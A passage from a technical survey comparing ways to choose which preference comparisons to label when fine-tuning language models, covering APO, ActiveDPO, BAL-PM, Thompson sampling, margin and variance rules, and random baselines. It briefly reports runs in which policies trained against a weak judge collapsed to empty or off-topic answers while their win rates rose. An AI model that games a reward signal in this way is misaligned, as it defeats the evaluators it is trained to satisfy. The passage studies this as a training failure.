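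With 50 comparisons of each kind, even the fivefold gain disappears. Random selection then splits the labels 10 and 10 on average, which leaves a variance of 0.4 in each direction, the same as the design. The design's only remaining advantage is that it prevents uneven draws, such as 12 and 8, which would leave variances of 0.33 and 0.5.

### What the theory proves about uniform sampling

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove this intuition as a theorem in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. They construct a pool on which uniform sampling of prompts almost certainly fails. It has N prompts with two responses each, and the developer can collect only T labels, where T is much smaller than N. Every prompt but one has z = (1, 0), and the remaining prompt has z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), where α sets the scale of the reward, so the first response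 is better by α/2 on every prompt.

Uniform sampling will probably miss the odd prompt. If it does, and every label is correct, the best-fitting weights of length at most α are (α, 0). These weights rank the responses correctly on every ordinary prompt, but they predict a margin of −α/2 on the odd prompt, so the policy picks the worse response there and loses α/2 in reward. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes each label correct with probability 1 − 1/N. The probability of failure is then at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability of failure is at least 98%, and the loss is about 9.2.

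The proof depends on a linear reward, a budget far below the number of prompts, almost noiseless labels and, above all, evaluating a policy by its worst prompt. The loss averaged over all 10,000 prompts is below 0.001. The theorem shows that uniform sampling fails on at least one pool, but not how well it does on ordinary pools.

Das and colleagues propose an active rule, APO, which picks the prompt and pair of responses with the largest spread. On the constructed pool, it would reach the odd prompt within two labels, and one correct label of each kind is enough to rank every prompt correctly. More generally, they prove an upper bound on APO's worst-prompt loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of labels. Four times as many labels therefore halve the bound. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a linear reward with bounded features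 and weights.

The bound also grows with √κ, where κ is the largest value that 1/(p(1 − p)) can take. If margins can reach 3, κ is 22, and if they can reach 9, it is about 8,100. On the constructed pool, κ is roughly N². The bound for APO is therefore too loose to guarantee anything at the budgets where uniform sampling fails, and the support for APO there comes from the direct calculation.

Mehta and colleagues also prove a bound that shrinks with 1/√T and judge a policy by its worst prompt, but their theorem covers only their own active rule. They use uniform sampling as a baseline in their experiments and prove no lower bound for it. Instead of assuming a linear reward, they assume that both the reward and the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn one are smooth functions in a known class. Their rule picks the prompt with the widest gap between an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate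 of its best response, then compares the most promising response to that prompt with a random one. Das and colleagues object that a random opponent will nearly always lose, so the label provides little information.

Both groups also ran experiments on language models. Das and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to label comparisons from a pool of 5,000. A reward model trained on 5% of the pool, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Policies trained with the reward model from APO's 10% beat those trained with the reward model from a random 40% by 60 to 40.

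The win rate was the same in their second experiment, which used 2,000 labels from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For that test, however, they built a pool in which 56% of comparisons had a reward gap between −1 and 1, compared with 43% of the comparisons available. They wanted to show that careful selection matters, and expected random sampling to do badly.

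The version of APO in these experiments drops the factor p(1 − p) from the matrix to save computation. As long as the features stay fixed, its choices then don't depend on the labels or the predicted margins, so a developer could choose all the comparisons before buying any labels. This makes a team of annotators easier to manage, but it also means that these gains don't come from learning from earlier answers.

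Mehta and colleagues compared their rule with uniform sampling in eight combinations of model and dataset, using models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini labelled the comparisons and GPT-4o judged the results. Their rule did better, especially late in training. They describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they lacked the resources for many repeats.

### Using the policy's own gradients

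APO takes its features from a model that stays fixed while the policy changes. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, instead derive the spread from the policy under training. Their starting point is that a small change in the policy's parameters changes the implicit reward of a response by roughly the gradient of that reward times the change. Close to its current parameters, the policy therefore behaves like a linear reward model whose features are gradients. For each comparison they compute

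z = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂), score = √( zᵀ V⁻¹ z ), where V = Σ z zᵀ over the comparisons already selected

A comparison scores highly if its label would push the parameters in a direction that few earlier labels have pushed them. Two identical responses score zero because their gradients are identical, so the rule includes the factor that Qi and colleagues left out of their analysis. Like the practical version of APO, it omits p(1 − p), so the score doesn't depend on how close the predicted preference is to even.

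The supporting theorem bounds the error in the predicted margin by a constant times this score, plus a small remainder. It applies to very wide, fully connected networks trained with an extra regularisation term. Lin and colleagues argue that the conclusion also holds for transformers, the kind of network used in language models.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the method needs several approximations. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, cuts the gradient to 1–2% of its full size. A random projection then compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. Performance fell with fewer numbers and did not improve with more. The method recomputes gradients only once per batch of 50 labels but updates V after each selection within the batch.

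Lin and colleagues also rescale every gradient to a norm of one, because the raw score depends on the length of the response. They give two opposite accounts of this bias, one in which long texts have smaller gradients and the rule favours short responses, and another in which it favours long ones. Rescaling helped on WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions, and made little difference on Reddit summaries.

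In each round of the main experiment, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 comparisons, from which the rule picked 50. Lin and colleagues tested models of 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from three families on both datasets. A public reward model provided the preference labels and scored the trained policies on 100 prompts. Policies trained on ActiveDPO's selections generally earned higher rewards than those trained on random selections, but in one of the Llama-2 tests the methods had nearly converged by the last round. The largest-margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues did well on Gemma but worse than random on Llama-2. APO's results were inconsistent, but it was at a disadvantage in this comparison because, unlike the other methods, it did not generate new responses as the policy improved.

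Another test supports choosing comparisons to suit the policy. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same Gemma model on different example answers, then trained each copy separately on the same three sets of comparisons. The set that improved one copy's win rate most improved the other's least. If that pattern is common, a dataset selected for one model may be a poor choice for another.

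ActiveDPO needs a forward and a backward pass through the language model for every candidate comparison, while margin-based rules need only the forward pass. Lin and colleagues consider the extra computation worthwhile when human labels cost far more than computing.

### Redundant batches

Annotation teams work in batches, and spread-based rules tend to fill a batch with near-copies. In the lopsided pool, the second weight has a variance of 2 after two labels, and the eight remaining comparisons of that kind all have the same score. Labelling the first cuts the variance from 2 to 1.33, but labelling the eighth cuts it only from 0.44 to 0.40. A rule that scores the pool once per batch misses this difference, so if the pool held 300 of these comparisons, they could take up the whole batch. Scoring each batch as a unit would avoid this, but there are far too many possible batches to score, and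 even approximations that pick one comparison at a time are slow.

Melo and colleagues observed the problem when they applied BALD in batches of 320 to a pool of about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the first batch repeated some prompts more than ten times. BALD did no better than random selection on Reddit test data, whether the language model had 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had reported the same null result in 2022.

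The remedy, called BAL-PM, adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts:

score = information gain + β [ log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d ]

D(x) measures how far the prompt x is from its nearest neighbours among all the prompts in the language model's feature space, so it is large for unusual prompts. The count n(x) is the number of prompts already selected from that neighbourhood. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and β and d are constants that Melo and colleagues tuned. After each selection, the system raises the counts of the neighbouring prompts, which lowers their scores. This update is quick because the distances never change and the system retrains the ensemble only after the batch is complete.

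BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer training labels than random selection to fit the Reddit test labels equally well. On comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text absent from the pool, it needed 68% fewer. With the two larger language models, the reduction on Reddit was 31% to 33%. Removing either the diversity bonus or the ensemble's uncertainty from the score made the results worse, so diversity alone does not account for the gain. The bonus dominated the score early on, when the ensemble had little data, and the ensemble's uncertainty dominated later.

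These are some of the best results for active selection with real human labels, but the experimental setup favours the method. The pool contains only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with six to seven comparisons for each, so random selection also picks the same prompts repeatedly. A pool with one comparison per prompt would have fewer repeats for the method to avoid. Melo and colleagues also used about 33,000 further labelled comparisons to tune settings and decide when to stop training, more than the roughly 24,000 that the method acquired. They measured only how well the reward model predicted labels and did not train a policy with it.

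### Doubt about which response is best

A reward model can be unsure about comparisons that don't matter. Suppose every network in an ensemble ranks responses P and Q above R and S. The networks disagree a little about whether P is better than Q, but a lot about whether R is better than S. A rule that selects the pair with the most disagreement will pick R and S for labelling, although no network ranks either of them first.

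Double Thompson sampling avoids this. For each prompt, the system generates many candidate responses, draws one network at random from the ensemble, and selects the response that network scores highest. It then draws again, up to 30 times, until a network gives a different response the highest score. If none does, it picks the second response at random. It sends the two responses to the oracle. In the example, it would always compare P with Q. Either could be the best response, and the label helps to decide between them.

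Dwaracherla and colleagues compared this rule with three others, using 100 candidate responses per prompt from Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Passive exploration compares two ordinary samples. Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards, without estimating uncertainty. Infomax picks the pair whose win probability varies most across the ensemble. The researchers retrained each rule's reward model after every batch of 32 labels from the simulated annotator. They then measured performance on 2,048 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model chose one of 100 new responses, and the simulator compared that choice with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. They averaged the results over five runs.

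Double Thompson sampling performed best. It needed about a tenth of the 30,000 labels that passive exploration used to reach the same level, and its relative advantage appeared to grow with the number of labels. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information about rewards even when that information didn't help identify good responses. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules without uncertainty estimates, but it also performed much worse than double Thompson sampling.

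One prompt shows how this happens. The simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Under Boltzmann exploration, the reward model came to favor the wrong response and continued to do so. Under double Thompson sampling, the prediction was also wrong at times, but its uncertainty range always included the possibility that the preferred response was better, and by 40,000 labels the prediction was correct.

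The simulated labels were noisy, since the simulator gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time. But the same simulator also judged the results. All the responses came from the unchanged Gemini Nano model, so the gain over passive exploration can't come from a better policy. That makes the experiment cleaner evidence for selection than Google DeepMind's 2026 study, in which the policy also changed during labelling. However, the tenfold saving is for a reward model that picks from 100 finished responses, and Dwaracherla and colleagues did not fine-tune a policy to see whether the saving carries over.

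## The case for labelling comparisons with a large predicted gap

In the example of four comparisons, most of the rules described so far would leave C until last. Its predicted margin is 3.0, the ensemble's members hardly disagree, and a label will probably confirm the model's prediction. Muldrew and colleagues would label C first, because the model may be wrong, and DPO makes its largest corrections when a confident prediction turns out to be wrong.

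### The size of the correction

For one labelled comparison, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β w [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ], where w = σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) )

Here r is the implicit reward, and w is the probability that the policy gave to the wrong outcome. A wrong prediction with a margin of 3 gets nearly twice the weight of a predicted tie, and twenty times the weight of a correct prediction with the same margin.

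This is the reasoning behind the largest-margin rule, which Muldrew and colleagues call preference certainty. The larger of the two possible weights is σ of the margin's absolute value, so the rule ranks comparisons by the largest weight a label could give them.

Labelling whatever would change the model most is an older idea. *Active Learning for Speech Recognition* (2016) describes expected gradient length, a method that averages the length of the gradient over all the labels an example might receive. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) credits the method to Settles and colleagues. For DPO, averaging with the policy's own probabilities gives the expected weight of 2p(1 − p), which favours near-ties. Muldrew and colleagues instead choose comparisons in the hope of getting the label to which the policy assigns a low probability. They intend this for early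 fine-tuning, when the implicit rewards are still often wrong, and it helps only if confident mistakes are common enough.

A confident mistake in DPO also means that training has already pushed the policy the wrong way, because the margin measures change from the reference policy. Muldrew and colleagues set β to 0.2, so a margin of 3 means that training has multiplied the odds of writing the first response rather than the second by e^15, or about 3.3 million. Spread over 50 tokens, that is a factor of only 1.35 per token. If the second response is in fact better, the policy has learned the wrong preference, and a rule that labels only near-ties would leave that comparison unlabelled.

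### Entropy as a filter on prompts

Preference certainty can rank comparisons only after the policy has written both responses. Muldrew and colleagues also tried choosing prompts by predictive entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's response is:

H(x) = −E[ log π(y|x) ]

The average is over all possible responses, so they estimated it from eight samples per prompt, adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each. They cite earlier evidence that this quantity is a well-calibrated measure of a language model's uncertainty. But it doesn't depend on the oracle. A prompt can have high entropy just because the policy has dozens of equally good ways to phrase a summary. They also don't divide the estimate by length, so it tends to favour prompts that draw long responses.

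The hybrid rule selects prompts by entropy and then response pairs by preference certainty, on the theory that the policy's preferences are more likely to be wrong where its responses are unpredictable. For Reddit summaries, the system drew 8,192 prompts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, generated a pair of responses for each and labelled the 128 pairs with the largest predicted margins. Estimating the entropies took about 65,000 sampled responses per round, while using preference certainty alone took about 4,000.

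### Film reviews and Reddit summaries

Muldrew and colleagues compared random selection, entropy, certainty and the hybrid on two tasks. In one, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters had to turn the first 8 to 16 tokens of a film review into a positive review. In the other, a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled 128 comparisons per round. For the film reviews, it was instructed to prefer the more positive text and also to consider grammar, consistency and repetition.

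After each evaluated round, the policy answered 1,024 test prompts. GPT-4 compared its film reviews with those of the initial model, and its summaries with human-written ones. The table gives average win rates over nine runs with different random seeds. It leaves out the results at 128 labels, where the four methods were level.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
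| Film reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The clearest result is for film reviews at 256 labels, where certainty led random selection by six points, with standard errors below one point. Interpolating between the random results gives an estimate of about 450 randomly chosen labels to match 256 chosen by certainty, and about 700 to match 512. On summaries, the four-point lead at 512 labels is between two and three standard errors, and the one-point lead at 256 is well within the noise.

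Entropy alone did about as well as random selection. The hybrid beat certainty alone on film reviews from 512 labels onwards, but not consistently on summaries. Muldrew and colleagues recommend certainty alone because it is simpler.

They also ran a version on the film reviews that needed less compute. In each round, it took a single gradient step from the current weights on the newest batch instead of retraining from the original weights. Selecting by certainty again clearly beat random selection, though with only three seeds.

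GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates measure how quickly a policy learns GPT-4's preferences. For film reviews, those preferences were largely for positive sentiment, which is easy to learn from a few hundred labels.

### Whether the rule finds mistakes

To check their explanation, Muldrew and colleagues calculated the probability that the policy's implicit rewards gave to the response GPT-4 preferred in each selected comparison. They plotted histograms for each selection method, using all nine runs. A probability below 0.5 means the policy had the order wrong. Random selection produced a fairly even spread, while selecting by certainty produced many comparisons on which the policy was confidently wrong.

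This confirms that the model made confident mistakes. It is weaker evidence that training on them caused the gain, because Muldrew and colleagues did not remove them from the training data to see whether the gain disappeared. The size of a margin also doesn't show whether a confident prediction is right or wrong, so the rule selects both kinds for labelling.

As training succeeds, more of the comparisons with a large predicted gap should be ones the model already predicts correctly. Lin and colleagues, who found the rule worse than random selection overall in tests on Llama-2, report that it did well in the first round and badly later. They suggest that by then most predictions with large gaps were correct, so the model could learn little from labels for them. The results on film reviews fit this account, since the lead over random selection fell from six points to two, although win rates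 near 0.9 also leave less room for a lead. On summaries, however, the lead grew from one point to four, which the account doesn't explain.

The hybrid has done less well in tests on newer models, and Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain over random selection. However, the case for large gaps does not depend only on correcting mistakes. The new rules from Melikidze and colleagues favour large gaps because strongly contrasting answers should give a cleaner training signal.

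### Weighing the update under either label

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* that a selection rule should consider what happens under both labels. They give the example of a sensible response paired with gibberish. DPO would make a very large correction if the oracle preferred the gibberish, but the oracle will not, so the label is wasted.

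They treat the length of the gradient as a random variable with two possible values, one for each label, and score a comparison by

mean gradient length / standard deviation of gradient length

This is the Sharpe ratio from finance, which weighs an investment's return against its risk. Belakaria and colleagues want updates that are large on average and unlikely to be small.

Computing two gradients for every candidate would be slow, but DPO offers a shortcut. Swapping the label reverses the direction of the gradient and changes its length only through the weight w. The second gradient is therefore |γ| times as long as the first, where |γ| depends only on the predicted margin, and the length itself cancels out of the ratio. If both labels are equally likely, the score is

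(1 + |γ|) / | 1 − |γ| |

Belakaria and colleagues call this version SHARP. A second version, W-SHARP, uses the policy's own probabilities for the two labels.

SHARP and W-SHARP both pick near-ties, despite what the gibberish example might suggest. Some algebra shows that |γ| equals e^m, where m is the predicted margin, so the SHARP score equals 1/tanh(|m|/2). That is infinite at a tie, 20 at a margin of 0.1, and about 1.1 at a margin of 3. The W-SHARP score reduces to 1/sinh(|m|/2), which also falls steadily as the margin grows. Muldrew and colleagues start from the same gradient but pick comparisons with large predicted margins.

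When both labels are equally likely, the two possible weights add up to one, so their mean is 0.5 whatever the margin, and the score depends only on how far apart they are. Because the gradient's length cancels, the score no longer reflects the size of the update. Two identical responses would get the highest possible score, although labelling them would change nothing.

Belakaria and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains Reddit comments. The system selected 64 comparisons from each draw of 384 existing ones and took one gradient step using the dataset's labels for those 64. It repeated this until it had used 28,672 labels. GPT-4o then compared the policy's responses with the ones the dataset marked as preferred.

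Both versions beat ordinary DPO, with win rates up to 5% higher. They performed about equally well, and Belakaria and colleagues infer from this that a prior guess about the label may not be needed. A simpler explanation, which follows from the algebra, is that the two scores rank any batch of comparisons in the same order. The experiments support labelling near-ties, but they did not include the largest-margin rule.

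### Prompts that divide the responses

Large gaps can also guide the choice of prompts. Ask a model "Are you an AI assistant?" several times and the answers will be much the same. Ask it how to hack a computer and some answers may be refusals while others comply. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, would spend the label budget on the second kind of prompt. Their criterion, preference variance, is the variance of the predicted win probability over pairs of responses from the policy. Each pair counts in both orders, so the mean probability is always one half:

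PVar(x) = average over pairs of ( p(y₁ beats y₂) − ½ )²

It ranges from 0, when every pair is a predicted tie, to 0.25, when every pair has a certain winner.

Preference variance depends on how many responses differ, as well as on how much. Suppose a prompt has three good responses and two bad ones, with a margin of 3 between any good response and any bad one and no difference within each group. Six of the ten pairs have a clear winner, and the preference variance is 0.12. If only one of the five responses is bad, four pairs have a clear winner and the variance is 0.08, although the largest gap is still 3. However bad that one response is, it can't raise the variance above 0.10. A single piece of gibberish therefore affects preference variance less than it affects a rule based on the largest gap.

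Guo and colleagues support the criterion with a theorem that bounds the DPO gradient for a prompt by a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. This is only an upper bound, so a high variance doesn't guarantee a large gradient. A more serious limitation is that the proof treats the preferred and rejected responses as independent draws from the policy, which amounts to assuming that labels are unrelated to quality. At the start of DPO, every implicit reward is zero, so the variance is also zero and the theorem implies that the policy can't learn. In practice it does learn, because real labels consistently favour some responses over others.

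In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate preference variance using probabilities from an outside reward model, applied to five responses per prompt. A second theorem connects this estimate to the gradient by adding error terms to the variance. If the reward model and the policy's implicit reward differ by one point on a single response, the added error is at least 2, which is eight times the largest possible variance. The case for preference variance therefore depends on the experiments.

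In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues ranked the prompts in two datasets and trained separate policies on the top half, a random half and the bottom half. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent, corrected for response length.

| Policy | Prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
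| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The standard errors are typically one to two points, so most of these gains would be unconvincing individually, but their consistency is stronger evidence. When Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a lower β, the top half also beat the random half in all four cases, by 0.9 to 2.8 points.

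However, the same reward model ranked the prompts and supplied the labels, and each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to its prompt. Prompts with high variance therefore tended to produce pairs with wide gaps, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Guo and colleagues also compared choosing prompts by preference variance with choosing them by the largest gap between any two responses. They used two other datasets and reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Choosing by preference variance gave the higher length-corrected win rate in all six combinations, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. In two of the six, choosing by the largest gap did worse than training on the half of the prompts with the lowest variance.

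Guo and colleagues got their most striking result by training Llama-3.1-8B on only the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance, this time with the dataset's original labels. Its length-corrected win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for a policy trained on the whole dataset. They call the labels human, but a model judge produced them, as Melikidze and colleagues explain. Guo and colleagues also did not train a policy on a random tenth, so any 6,000 prompts might have done as well.

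## The case for choosing at random

An acquisition rule can help only if some comparisons are much more useful to label than others and random sampling would pick too few of the most useful ones. Oh and colleagues doubt that this is often true of modern language models. They argue that pretraining has already given the model most of what it needs, so its own responses are varied and relevant enough that almost any pair is worth labelling.

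### What pretraining leaves to be learned

The argument rests on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which dates from 2023. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes it as the view that a model acquires its knowledge during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this measurable by estimating the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given standard on a task. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, a few kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model.

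A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so even a one-kilobyte file would take at least 8,000 labels if all of its information had to come from the oracle. The hypothesis has known limits. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes were enough to make a base model safe and non-toxic, but left a gap on mathematics problems and TruthfulQA. *Represented but misread* also notes that the gains from post-training keep growing with more data. The argument from pretraining should therefore be stronger for tone and refusals than for tasks that draw on knowledge.

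How often the policy already writes good responses matters most when choosing comparisons. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, and describes good coverage as necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed. If a policy answers a prompt well one time in three, two random samples will include exactly one good answer 44% of the time. If it answers well only one time in fifty, this happens 4% of the time, and a rule that picks from many samples can improve on random choice by much more.

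### Why the divergence penalty favours simple sampling

There is a mathematical version of this argument in Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. When a learner has to try actions to find out how good they are, the best action may be one it has hardly tried, so standard algorithms deliberately seek out uncertain ones. Preference-based fine-tuning is different because it penalises divergence from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy π satisfies

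e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β)

The best policy produces a response at most e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does, no matter how good the response is. Ordinary sampling will therefore find every response that the best policy often produces, though perhaps slowly.

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse draws a prompt at random, takes one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, gets a label and refits the model, with no bonus for uncertainty. They prove that, with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, its total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Without that penalty, the classical lower bound grows with the square root. In their simulations, the algorithm did about as well as more elaborate ones that seek out uncertainty.

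The bound is also multiplied by e^(1/β), which weakens the guarantee. That factor is about 150 at the β of 0.2 that Muldrew and colleagues used, and about 22,000 at the 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used. Two methods can also have the same logarithmic growth even if one needs ten times as many labels as the other.

Wu and colleagues' result is also consistent with Das and colleagues' theorem. The result concerns a policy's average performance over prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training prompts, while the theorem concerns its performance on the worst prompt.

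Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a faster rate for the easier goal of having the reward model identify the best response to each prompt. Even if every response comes from the reference policy without any selection, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt beats all the alternatives by at least a fixed margin. Language models can usually phrase the same answer in several equally good ways, so the assumption, taken literally, fails for most prompts. Kang intends it to apply where the best response differs from the others in a way that users would notice.

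### Random against active selection

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on four policies, Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 10,000 examples each for harmlessness and helpfulness from Anthropic's data, and 10,000 for instruction following from UltraFeedback. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, each policy went through 625 steps of DPO on comparisons between its own fresh responses. The active arm used the hybrid rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which selects first by entropy and then by largest margin. The random arm had the same label budget.

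Oh and colleagues used several judges, both to label comparisons and to measure the trained policy's win rate against its starting point. The judges included a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, a safety-oriented one called Beaver, a strong one called Skywork, and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues ran each arm with three random seeds and tested the trained policies on seven standard benchmarks to check whether general capability had declined.

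In the reported results for 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. In six of those ten, the average for random selection appears to include a run in which training broke down. In the other four, active selection led by two points or less.

With GPT-5 judges, random selection was ahead every time. The table gives win rates in per cent.

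| Task | Policy | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |

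Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit. In these six results it did harm. The active arm lost to the random arm by up to 19 points, and in two of the results the policy ended slightly below the 50% it started from. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation from pretraining. If the policy's own responses were so rich that any choice of comparisons would do, the two arms should have tied. Some comparisons must have been worth more than others, and the active rule picked less useful ones. One possible reason is that most large-margin predictions soon become correct.

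The active arm also took about 20 times as long to run. One cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds on an Nvidia H200 GPU, compared with 8.95 seconds for random selection. The extra time, nearly three minutes per cycle, matters a great deal when a reward model supplies labels at almost no cost, but much less when people label the pairs.

### Runs that collapse

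The benchmarks revealed failures that did not show up in the win rates. On the harmlessness task, some policies trained with the weak DeBERTa judge reached win rates above 90% while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10%. When asked what naphthalene does, one policy trained with that judge replied that an election had not been rigged.

Oh and colleagues also followed a Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge. At the start, its responses averaged 206 characters. By step 200 the average had fallen to 59, and 10 of the 16 sampled responses were empty. By step 500 all 16 were empty. Over the same period the win rate rose from 50% to more than 70%. An empty response can't contain anything harmful, which may explain the higher win rate.

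Whether a run collapsed seemed to depend partly on luck. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness with Beaver, benchmark accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with random selection and +0.06 ± 0.36 points with active selection (mean ± standard deviation over three seeds). The standard deviation for random selection is too large for all three runs to have lost about ten points. The figures would fit two runs losing less than half a point and the third losing about 28. In this pattern, called seed-level collapse, one run fails completely while the others are fine, although the runs differ only in the seed that controls their random choices. The average then describes none of the runs, and with three seeds a single failure can decide which method appears better.

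With DeBERTa as the judge, Gemma-2B averaged −12.35 ± 14.08 in the random arm and −0.39 ± 0.84 in the active arm. Oh and colleagues suggest that the active rule's filtering may protect fragile models, though they don't claim a significant reduction in variance. In their instruction-following results, however, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than nine points on average under both methods when Skywork was the judge, again with very large standard deviations. Across all 27 combinations, this pattern appears in six random arms and three active ones. If each reflects one failed run, then six of 81 random runs failed and three of 81 active runs did, a difference that could easily be chance. A better judge seems to protect models more dependably, since no run with a GPT-5 judge shows any sign of collapse.

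### How far the result reaches

Oh and colleagues point out that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Their rule doesn't account for spread, so the experiment provides little evidence about methods that look for disagreement within an ensemble. They didn't test the smallest-margin rule either.

The number of labels also matters. The training settings imply about 10,000 labels per run, each used for four updates. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 or fewer, and active selection's lead on film reviews was already shrinking by then. A rule that reaches a given win rate with half the labels can still end up no better than random selection once both stop improving. Oh and colleagues report only the finished policies, so they could have missed an early advantage, although this wouldn't explain why active selection finished well behind with GPT-5 judges.

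*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also used UltraFeedback prompts and fresh responses from small policies, but it reached the opposite conclusion with a different rule. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses and each of 20 reward networks votes for the best. The oracle labels the prompts that split the vote. For the rest, the networks' average prediction serves as the label. In a separate check, that prediction matched the oracle's choice 76% of the time.

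The important test is their control, which sent the same proportion of prompts to the oracle but picked them at random, with nothing else changed. Over three seeds with Llama-3.2-1B, sending the disputed prompts gave a higher average win rate than sending random ones at every label budget the two versions shared. So when the responses come from the policy itself, choosing which prompts to label can still help. The control doesn't test whether actively choosing pairs helps, because both versions used the same active rule for that.

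The evidence also has weaknesses. Singhal and colleagues ran the control on only one model, and they used the same noiseless reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. On Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with AERO had a style-corrected score of 17.2%. Ordinary online DPO scored 17.7% and the policy before training scored 17.0%, so the benchmark barely distinguished the three. AERO did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a length-corrected win rate of 44.4% after 18,300 labels, compared with 40.5% for online DPO after 38,400. But that comparison uses one run of each method and mixes the effect of selection with that of the extra labels from the networks.

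AERO's three runs with the 1-billion-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours, 2.4 times the 67 that online DPO took. Not every active method, then, has the twentyfold overhead that Oh and colleagues measured.

In other recent studies, too, whether active selection beats random selection depends on the selection rule. Melikidze and colleagues found that established bandit rules did worse than random pairs, while their own large-gap rules did better. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection clearly beat random selection with three ways of estimating uncertainty, including an ensemble, but not with dropout or the paper's own method. Lin and colleagues found gains from their own method, but report that selection methods perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data. The finding about larger models fits the argument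 from pretraining.

Selecting pairs also failed to help in *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), which turns 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a model instead of training on them. Random pairs gave a higher average win rate (69.8%) than pairs chosen for high quality, low quality, large gaps or small gaps. However, random pairs gave a win rate of only 46.6% when the instructions were written in another way.

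### Why random selection is hard to beat elsewhere

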